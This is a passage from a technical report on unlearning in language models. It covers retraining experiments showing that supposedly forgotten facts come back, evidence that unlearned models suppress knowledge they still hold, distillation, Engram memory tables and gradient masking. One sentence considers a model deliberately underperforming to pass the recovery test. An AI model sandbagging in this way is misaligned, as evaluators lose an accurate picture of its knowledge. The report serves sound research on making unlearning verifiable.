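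A model that has learned to refuse doesn't meet this standard if an earlier layer still holds the date. An edit that overrides the old answer, like the extra neuron for Merkel, doesn't meet it either. Making the true date less likely than every false one also fails the standard, because the true date is then easy to pick out. On questions with four choices, a model that has lost the facts should therefore score about 25%, not zero.

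### Years that come back together

Nobody can calculate the mutual information for a large model, so Deeb and Roger estimated it with an experiment. They made a model unlearn a set of facts, retrained it on four-fifths of them, and tested it on the rest. If the model has only learned to withhold answers of a certain kind, retraining on some of them may make it give the others again. But the retraining can't teach the model the remaining facts, because the year of one event can't be inferred from the year of another.

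They used four sets of questions for Llama 3 with 8 billion weights. Three sets covered facts from pre-training: the years of major events in the 20th century, general knowledge from MMLU, and hazardous subjects. The fourth covered random birth years for invented people, which they first taught the model by fine-tuning. Each time they trained on 628 questions and tested on 157. The unlearning used plain sentences and the test used multiple-choice questions, so a method couldn't succeed just by suppressing one format. They also tuned each method so that the model's accuracy on other knowledge fell by no more than 5%.

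Their measure is the recovery rate:

recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining / accuracy of the original model after the same retraining

For the facts from pre-training, the recovery rate was at least 88% with gradient difference, RMU and training on wrong answers. If the original model scored 75%, for example, the unlearned one would score at least 66%. Since guessing gives 25%, a model that had lost all the facts would still have a recovery rate of 33% in this example. If we count only the points above guessing, 88% becomes 82%, so the model had still kept most of the facts.

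Deeb and Roger increased the strength of the unlearning method RMU until the model's accuracy on knowledge it was supposed to keep fell to 25%, but retraining still brought back the years of the events.

For the invented birthdays, RMU again had a high recovery rate, but this time the other two methods had rates below 35%. That is close to what guessing would give if the original model knew nearly all of the birthdays, so these two methods may really have removed them. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes superficial changes that further training can easily reverse, though they tried only one set of fine-tuned facts.

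Many tests of unlearning use invented people to avoid exposing anyone's real data. Shi Zenglin's team built its benchmark from 1,000 made-up profiles with generated faces, jobs and salaries. A model has to learn these profiles through extra training, so a method that works on them may fail on a real person's birth date that the model learned in pre-training.

In a further experiment, Deeb and Roger made sure that the facts stayed in the weights during unlearning. They trained only the first half of the model's layers on invented birthdays, until the model got 98% of them right. They then froze those layers and trained the second half to unlearn some of the birthdays and keep the others. The model's accuracy was then 35% on the birthdays it had unlearned and 82% on the ones it was meant to keep. Retraining on some of the unlearned birthdays raised accuracy on the other unlearned ones to 83%.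 The first half of the layers still held the birthdays, and the second half had learned to block particular ones.

The test can show that a model still contains facts, but it can't prove that they have been removed. If a method blocked each fact in a different part of the model, relearning some of them might not unblock the others. The test also doesn't work for skills such as programming, which can't be split into independent pieces. *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights*, a post about the study, adds that it would be relatively hard for a model to pass by deliberately underperforming, because the test trains it to answer questions of the same kind.

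### Other routes to the same fact

Even without retraining a model, testers often find facts it had supposedly lost. Microsoft Research's *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember* (2026) describes a controlled study in which standard tests suggested that a model had forgotten, but changed questions and carefully chosen prompts suggested otherwise. Researchers from Microsoft and the University of Massachusetts recovered the facts in up to 84.3% of tests, according to eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft Study Finds AI Models Can Reveal Forgotten Facts* (2026).

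*Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning* (2026) reports that changing the language of the test alone can change whether an unlearned model appears to have forgotten a fact. Its main experiment covers only one unlearning method and invented facts, so the size of the effect may differ for other methods or real facts. The paper still makes a sensible recommendation that anyone who claims a model has forgotten something should list the ways they tried to retrieve it.

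*On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2026) describes another case of a model storing a fact that it doesn't state. After unlearning postcodes with a form of gradient ascent, a model answered with nonsense and was measured as having forgotten them completely. But the scores that a model gives to possible answers can still reveal the right one. When the researchers used these scores instead of the model's usual output, the measured forgetting fell sharply, in one case to 3%.

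A damaged model can also appear to have forgotten private information successfully. Shi Zenglin's team asked a model treated with an earlier method which city someone lived in, and it repeated a single word. It gave the same word when they asked for the hair colour of a person in a photograph. Such a model scores very well if the only measure is how little private information it reveals. The team therefore scores forgetting, retention of other knowledge, the ability to read images and the coherence of the answers separately.

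Sometimes the model can infer the deleted fact from others. Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, note that most methods target only the fact itself and leave related facts in place. A model might lose the man's date of birth but retain the fact that he turned 30 on the day of a particular World Cup final. Wang and colleagues' method finds such chains of facts and unlearns some of the links as well. In their experiments, this made forgetting considerably deeper while the model stayed useful. But it requires deleting facts that nobody asked the company to remove, and the company has to decide how many.

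The target fact can also be stored in the embedding table, which methods that edit the MLPs leave unchanged. Suslik, Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Don't Forget Your Embeddings*, suspect that this is partly why people can recover erased knowledge, and propose a method for cleaning the token vectors too. This probably matters more for a person whose name is a single distinctive token than for one whose name is made up of common tokens shared with thousands of other people.

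### How a model blocks an answer

Shone and Dunlap, who also described the "John" neuron, provide the most detailed evidence of concealment. They examined publicly available models that had undergone unlearning on cybersecurity text and concluded that most of the methods appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it.

The Chinese technology outlet 新智元's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026) reports a test of 23 models on 1,987 multiple-choice questions. When the models had to choose a letter from A to D, some scored close to 25%, about what guessing would give. Shone and Dunlap then removed the letters and compared the probabilities that each model gave to the full text of the answers. In 14 of the 23 models, the right answer still had the highest probability for most of the questions that the model had answered correctly before unlearning.

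Evidence from the neurons suggests two ways of hiding an answer. Some methods, including those that looked most successful in the ordinary test, seem to create a kind of trigger, so that text about cybersecurity disrupts the model's internal computation but the model still works normally with other text. With gradient ascent and three other methods, the right answer seems to form partway through the layers, and the model then suppresses it shortly before the output. These methods strengthened some neurons that are active on all text, usually by a factor of 3 to 50.

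In several models, a few dozen of about 460,000 neurons were enough to account for the suppression of some answers. In two others, much of the effect came from a single shift in the activations. The right answer ranked first 72% to 84% of the time without the shift, compared with 32% to 47% with it. Such small changes could suppress the answers only because the models still stored the facts.

This agrees with what Deeb and Roger found from the outside, but ranking four answers is easier than producing one. A right answer might also sound more plausible than the wrong ones to a model that had never learned it, so models trained without the cybersecurity text would be a good control. We also can't conclude that the other nine models had lost the knowledge, because a different test might still find it.

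Removing one ordinary fact at the level of neurons is also difficult because many neurons can be involved. In Shone and Dunlap's companion study, changing a model's answer took between 44 and 273 neurons for 15 of 18 facts, according to 新智元. When they disabled the neurons involved in recalling that Gabriel García Márquez wrote *One Hundred Years of Solitude*, the model named Jorge Luis Borges, another famous Latin American writer. A model that has lost a man's date of birth may likewise make up a plausible one, which he might also object to.

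### A student that starts from nothing

If unlearning leaves the fact in the old weights, one solution is to stop using them. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, first showed that a model can retain knowledge even when it behaves exactly as if it had never learned it.

They trained a small model with 100 million weights on equal amounts of English and Korean, and a second one on the English text alone, as an ideal example of a model without Korean. They then trained the bilingual model to match the English model's probabilities on both languages until the two were almost identical in their outputs. But when they trained both models on Korean text, the formerly bilingual one learned the language much faster. A third model, which had started from random weights and learned to match the same probabilities, was about as slow as the English one. The results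 were similar when the unwanted skill was multiplication and division instead of Korean.

A simple example shows why the starting weights matter. Suppose an early layer adds 1 to the score of the man's true birth year, and unlearning has added a neuron in a later layer that subtracts 1. The two cancel out, so the model's output no longer favours the year. If later training on something else weakens the neuron to −0.6, the score rises to 0.4 and the model starts to favour the year again. A new student that learns from the model's output is trained only on the total, which is zero. Nothing in that training teaches it either part, so later training has nothing to uncover.

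A company has no ideal model to copy, so Lee and colleagues used ordinary unlearning to make the teacher. They applied gradient difference, RMU or a method that makes the model's predictions on the forget set as even as possible, and then distilled the result into a student with random weights, using forward KL. Every student relearned the unwanted skill much more slowly than its teacher, and some relearned it almost as slowly as a model trained without the relevant data. The result depended on the teacher, and RMU did worst in arithmetic. Its teacher got only 62% of the addition and subtraction problems right and still solved 6.8% of the others, compared with 80% and 1.3% for the teacher with even predictions.

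This method doesn't require sorting the whole training set, since labelling about 0.01% of the pre-training data was enough to make the teacher. The distillation data can include Korean text because the student learns the teacher's useless predictions for that text rather than the text itself.

### The price of starting again

Training a student from scratch is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the old weights only partly before the distillation. They call this method UNDO, and it changes the weights to

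θ′ = (1 − α) θ + αβN

where θ stands for the weights after unlearning, N is random noise, and α and β set the amount of damage. With α = 0.6 and β = 0.1, for example, a weight of 0.5 and a noise value of 0.2 give 0.212. The old weight shrinks to 0.2 and the noise adds 0.012. If α is zero nothing changes, and if both are 1 only noise remains. The model then learns to match the undamaged version again.

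More damage made the unlearning harder to reverse but took more training to repair. For Korean, α = 0.2 helped noticeably, while arithmetic needed at least 0.55. At its strongest setting, UNDO matched a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, using 60% to 80% of the computation that retraining required.

Results were less impressive on a larger model. Lee and colleagues tested UNDO on the 2-billion-weight Gemma 2, using a benchmark of hazardous knowledge. The unlearning became harder to reverse, but the model's MMLU score fell by 4.88% on average, and other methods offered a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues think this is because they could distil on only 0.015% as much text as the model was originally trained on. That may be right, but they didn't test it by distilling on more text.

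None of these experiments removed a single fact about one person. Recognising a language in a text is much easier than finding every sentence that bears on one man's age, and a teacher that still gives his birth date in some contexts could pass it on. Lee and colleagues' students learned only from the teacher's probabilities, but Switch Distillation teaches most tokens from the text alone, so it would put the date back if the text contained it. Soft labels can also carry information that isn't visible in the teacher's text, as the experiments on subliminal learning found.

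A new student may also recall fewer of the facts the company wanted to keep, even if it scores well on MMLU, as in He and colleagues' experiments. The company should therefore test it on open-ended questions about unrelated people as well as questions about the man who made the request.

Distilling a whole model for a single request makes little sense. If the company keeps its weights private, it can block the date in the chatbot's output, test the block with different wordings and languages, and leave the date out of the next model's training data. It should call this blocking, not deletion. If it plans to distil a smaller model anyway, it can collect such requests and do the unlearning first, with little extra work. A company that publishes its weights has more reason to unlearn and distil, because anyone who downloads them can train the model further and bypass any output filter. Researchers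 have also tried confining some knowledge during training to weights that they can later remove, as Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* describes (see the next case).

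## Models with a separate store for facts

A company could delete a man's date of birth from a model much more easily if it knew which weights held such facts. One way is to decide where to put them before training. In January 2026, researchers at Peking University and the Chinese company DeepSeek published Engram, a large table in which a model looks up short sequences of words. DeepSeek has since built it into one of its main models. Another method trains an ordinary network but confines knowledge of a chosen subject to a few marked weights, which the developer can later set to zero.

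### Looking up a name

Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*, start from the way models process names. A model without a table needs about six layers to work out that "Diana, Princess of Wales" means a particular woman and not a country. The result is the same every time, so a table could supply it directly. Engram does this in four steps:

1. Tokens that differ only in details such as capital letters get the same number. This shrinks a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens by 23%.
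2. At each position, the model takes the last two tokens and the last three. At "Merkel" in the prompt about her mother tongue, these are "angela merkel" and "of angela merkel".
3. A fixed formula, or hash, turns each sequence into a row number. Each length has eight hashes with a table for each, so the model fetches 16 rows. Unrelated sequences sometimes share a row, because there are far more sequences than rows, but they are unlikely to share all eight.
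4. The model joins the rows into one vector, e, and adds a transformed copy of it to the residual stream.

A gate, α, sets the strength of that copy:

α = σ(n(h) · n(Ke) / √d)

contribution = α Ve

Here h is the current vector in the residual stream, d is its number of entries, K and V are learned matrices, n rescales a vector to a standard size, and σ, as before, gives a number between 0 and 1. In the main experiments d was 2,560, so if we ignore some learned scaling, a cosine of just 0.05 between the two vectors gives a gate of 0.93, and a cosine of −0.05 gives 0.07.

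The model needs a gate because the words alone determine which rows it fetches. "Princess of Wales" fetches the same rows whether the text is about Diana or Catherine, so attention has to bring in the rest of the context. The need for context also affects where the table should go. In a 12-layer model, a single table worked best at layer 2, after attention had gathered a little context but before the network had mostly finished assembling names. Splitting the same table between layers 2 and 6 worked slightly better.

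Because the addresses are fixed, a server can also work out which rows it will need as soon as it has the text, and fetch them from ordinary memory instead of scarce GPU memory. Storing a table of 100 billion weights this way slowed the test models by at most 2.8%.

### Better reasoning, few extra facts

Cheng and colleagues tested how many weights to put in the table. They used mixture-of-experts models, in which most weights are idle for any given token, and moved different shares of the idle weights from the experts to the table, keeping the total number of weights and the computation per token the same. The models predicted text best with 20% to 25% of the idle weights in the table. With about 60% there, they did roughly as well as with no table.

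The researchers then trained larger models on 262 billion tokens. These are some of the scores:

| | Experts only | Same size, with table | Larger table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total weights (billions) | 26.7 | 26.7 | 39.5 |
| Weights in the table (billions) | 0 | 5.7 | 18.5 |
| PopQA (obscure facts) | 19.2 | 19.4 | 21.2 |
| TriviaQA (quiz questions) | 48.8 | 50.7 | 51.8 |
| MMLU (broad knowledge) | 57.4 | 60.4 | 60.6 |
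| DROP (questions about a passage) | 55.7 | 59.0 | 60.7 |
| BBH (reasoning) | 50.9 | 55.9 | 57.5 |

At the same total size, the model with a table was barely better on obscure facts than the model without one, but its gain on reasoning was much larger. The small gain on facts is less surprising if a weight can hold only a limited number of bits, wherever it is in the model. The table seems to help mainly by reducing how much processing the early layers must do. The vectors in layer 5 of the model with a table were most similar to those in about layer 12 of the model without one, which would leave more layers for other processing.

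Some of the advantage could come from the training settings. In the tests of different splits, Cheng and colleagues used identical settings for every model. Kocur (2026), in *Bigger Model or Bigger Table?*, tested a similar table on much smaller models, trained on Polish text printed before 1918, and tuned the learning rate separately for models with and without the table. This cut the gain from the table by between 34% and 54%. After tuning, adding a table about as large as the network helped as much as making the network 34% larger at the smallest size and 16% larger at the largest. Table weights take little compute to run, but each helped at most about a third as much as an ordinary weight. Kocur's figures measure how well the models predict text in general, not how many facts they know.

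### Switching the table off

To find out what the table does, Cheng and colleagues suppressed its output in the trained model and left the network unchanged. The model kept 29% to 44% of its score on tests of factual knowledge, with the lowest share on TriviaQA, but 81% to 93% on reading comprehension. They conclude that the table is the main store of the model's facts.

The contrast between the reading tests and TriviaQA is real, but two things exaggerate it. Several of the reading tests are multiple choice, so guessing keeps their scores up, while TriviaQA requires the model to produce the answer. The network also never ran without the table during training, and Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that this mismatch adds noise. The model trained without a table did nearly as well on TriviaQA as the one with its table intact. An ordinary network of this size can therefore hold those facts,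 but this one had learned to rely on the table.

Larger models give a more mixed picture. DeepSeek's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), describes a model with 552 billion weights in the network and 196 billion in Engram tables, which also look up sequences of four tokens. In *Let the Gate Decide*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) set all the tables to zero in this model and in Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, which has a similar table:

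| | PopQA | PopQA, table at zero | TriviaQA | TriviaQA, table at zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 52.4 | 15.6 | 82.8 | 68.4 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 39.6 | 26.7 | 75.4 | 65.7 |

DeepSeek's model lost 70% of its score on obscure facts but only 17% on TriviaQA, where the smaller research model had lost 71%. Its network has therefore learned many of the better-known facts itself despite the table, perhaps because it is much larger and was trained on 45 trillion tokens.

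Chen and colleagues also rounded the tables to about one bit per number. Scores fell by 6.2 points on the quarter of PopQA questions about the least popular subjects, but by only 1.5 points on the quarter about the most popular. Asked who wrote the novel *The Pianoplayers*, the model with rounded tables answered Ellen Gilchrist instead of Anthony Burgess. The gate was 0.035 at "The" and between 0.20 and 0.26 on the three tokens of "Pianoplayers", so an error in a row for a rare name affects the output far more than one in a row for a common word. Keeping extra precision only where the gate was large reduced the average from about 8 bits per lookup to 2.1, and lowered the score by only 0.2 points.

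These results, like those for the Obama neuron, don't show whether the rows contain facts or only identify the subject for later layers. Engram assembles names early, which suggests that identification is at least part of what it does.

### Other ways to build the store

Older memory layers use the current vector to find their entries. Product-key memory, from 2019, replaces an MLP with a very large set of keys and values, and selects the few keys that best match the vector. To avoid comparing the vector with every key, the layer splits it in half and compares each half with a short list. Two lists of 1,000 half-keys cover a million combinations with 2,000 comparisons. In 2024, Berges and colleagues built larger versions. According to Kocur, these outperformed ordinary models that used more than twice the computation. UltraMem, also based on product-key memory, improved the search. Unlike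 Engram's lookup, these layers can in principle find the same entry from a person's name or a description of them. But the server can't fetch these layers' entries in advance, because it has to compute the vector first.

A developer can also fill a table from another model. In *Memory Grafting*, Cheng, Guan and colleagues (2026) ran the million most frequent sequences of each length from two to four tokens through an already trained Qwen model and stored its vectors for the last token of each sequence. A new model looked up these vectors while it trained, and learned how to transform and gate them while the vectors themselves stayed frozen. For other sequences it used an ordinary Engram table. With 2.8 billion trainable weights, it averaged 53.9 over nine tests, compared with 52.4 for Engram alone and 52.0 for a model without a table.

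This passes knowledge between models without using text or probabilities, and the older model has to run only once. But none of the nine tests covers obscure facts, so we don't know whether any were transferred. There is some reason to doubt it, because the frozen table covers only frequent sequences, and Chen and colleagues found that the rows for rare sequences matter most.

### Editing a table

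A separate table is harder to edit than it looks because its rows are indexed by sequences of words, not by facts. The model looks up different rows for "Angela Merkel" and "Chancellor Merkel", but it uses the same rows for facts about her birthplace and her mother tongue. *EngramEdit* has the model write several phrasings of each fact, finds all the rows they use, and solves for the changes to those rows jointly. It penalises changes to rows that are also used for a lot of other text.

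On CounterFact, the edits worked for 99.5% of the original prompts and 97.0% of reworded ones, and the score on unrelated subjects fell only from 86.8 to 85.2. A method that instead edited the model's experts worked for 67.1% of reworded prompts and scored 63.5 on unrelated subjects. The first method corrects answers very well, but these results don't show that it deletes the old fact, which the network may still hold.

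Separate tables are more promising for facts that a company adds later. *User as Engram* (2026) stores facts about each user in a separate small table. A hundred facts take 88 kilobytes, compared with 14.2 megabytes for a low-rank adapter. The tables can be added together unless two sets of facts share trigger words, in which case the later set overwrites the earlier one. If a user asks for their data to be deleted, the company could remove their table, but this wouldn't affect anything the model had learned about them in pre-training.

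*A Language Model Architecture Whose Initial Weights an LLM Can Write* (Kim, November 2026) reports an early result from a small model that keeps its edits outside the network. Most of the model's weights are frozen tables of word statistics. Writing facts into these tables failed because the last few words before an answer are nearly always the same question template. Kim instead stores each new fact as a record containing the subject's name, the model's vector at the point where the answer should start, and the answer itself. If the name appears in the last 64 tokens and the current vector is close enough to the stored one, the system raises the answer's score above all others.

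After 10,000 edits, the model correctly answered 99.9% of the edited questions and 97.4% of the rephrased ones, and its answers to 98.2% of unrelated questions stayed the same. Anyone can read or delete a record. But the name has to appear word for word, so a question that describes Merkel without naming her wouldn't trigger the record. The record also supplies only an answer, so the network can't use the fact in further steps.

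### Confining a subject to marked weights

Tables separate facts from the rest of a model only loosely. A developer that knows before training which subject it may want to remove, such as dangerous biology, could leave that text out of the training data, but sorting billions of pages accurately is difficult. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) cites a classifier for hazardous biology that catches 98% of the relevant text, but more than half of what it flags is harmless.

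Gradient routing, which Cloud and colleagues proposed in 2024, keeps the text but controls which weights learn from it. Shilov and colleagues' version, selective gradient masking, marks a few neurons and attention heads in every layer for the unwanted subject. Training then depends on the label of each text:

- For text about the subject, the model runs normally, but only the marked weights change.
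- For text that is clearly about something else, the marked weights are zero, so the rest of the network learns to work without them.
- For text without a clear label, training is normal and all the weights can change.

After training, the developer permanently sets the marked weights to zero. A copy made before this step keeps the knowledge, so one training run can produce both a restricted model and a full one for trusted users.

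Knowledge from unlabeled text could still leak into the unmarked weights. To measure this, Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 64 million weights on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the subject to remove. In one run, a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, was unlabeled. After the deletion, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model that had seen 965,000 tokens of it, so less than 1% had leaked. If the labeled Spanish had instead been filtered out before training, the model would have learned from all 144 million unlabeled tokens.

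This is probably because the marked weights already handle Spanish, so they also learn most from new Spanish text. Gradient measurements support this explanation. Leakage fell as models grew from 8 to 64 million weights, which is encouraging, but commercial models are much larger.

### Biology without medicine

Removing biology from a model trained on Wikipedia was a harder test, because articles on medicine or chemistry also contain biology. The model had 254 million weights, and the researchers marked 64 of the 4,096 neurons and one of the 32 attention heads in each layer. They compared it with two models trained on filtered data, one without biology articles and the other also without articles on medicine, chemistry or the environment.

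Masking removed more biology than either filter, and the masked model remained better at neighbouring subjects than the strictly filtered one. But it lost some general ability, doing about as well on unrelated articles as an ordinary model trained with 5% less computation. Both filtered models did better on those articles than the ordinary model because they had spent more of their training on other text.

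The biology was also hard to restore. Shilov and colleagues retrained each model until it predicted biology as well as a model that had never lost it. This took 13 million tokens of biology after RMU (one of the unlearning methods from the previous case), 85 million after the weaker filter, and 92 million after either the strict filter or masking. Masking was therefore no better than strict filtering on this test, but it kept more knowledge of neighbouring subjects. A slightly weaker model may also relearn any subject more slowly. When the researchers adjusted for this, the masked model relearned at about the same rate as the weakly filtered one.

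All of these results measure how well the models predict text. The models were too small for meaningful tests of dangerous knowledge, and nobody checked whether particular facts had been removed. Someone could also supply the missing biology in the prompt, as with a filtered model.

Companies have adopted the table, but none has said it uses masking. When DeepSeek (2026) released V4.1-Flash in September, it retired the previous Flash model and began sending requests for the larger V4-Pro to the new model, so many people now use a model with an Engram table. DeepSeek added the table to make the model more capable, and nothing suggests that it uses the table to correct or delete facts. Masking is designed for deletion, but the developer has to choose the subject before training starts, which could suit a field like dangerous biology. It wouldn't help the man with the date of birth unless the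 company had marked personal data from the beginning, and even then, setting those weights to zero would remove everyone else's personal data too.
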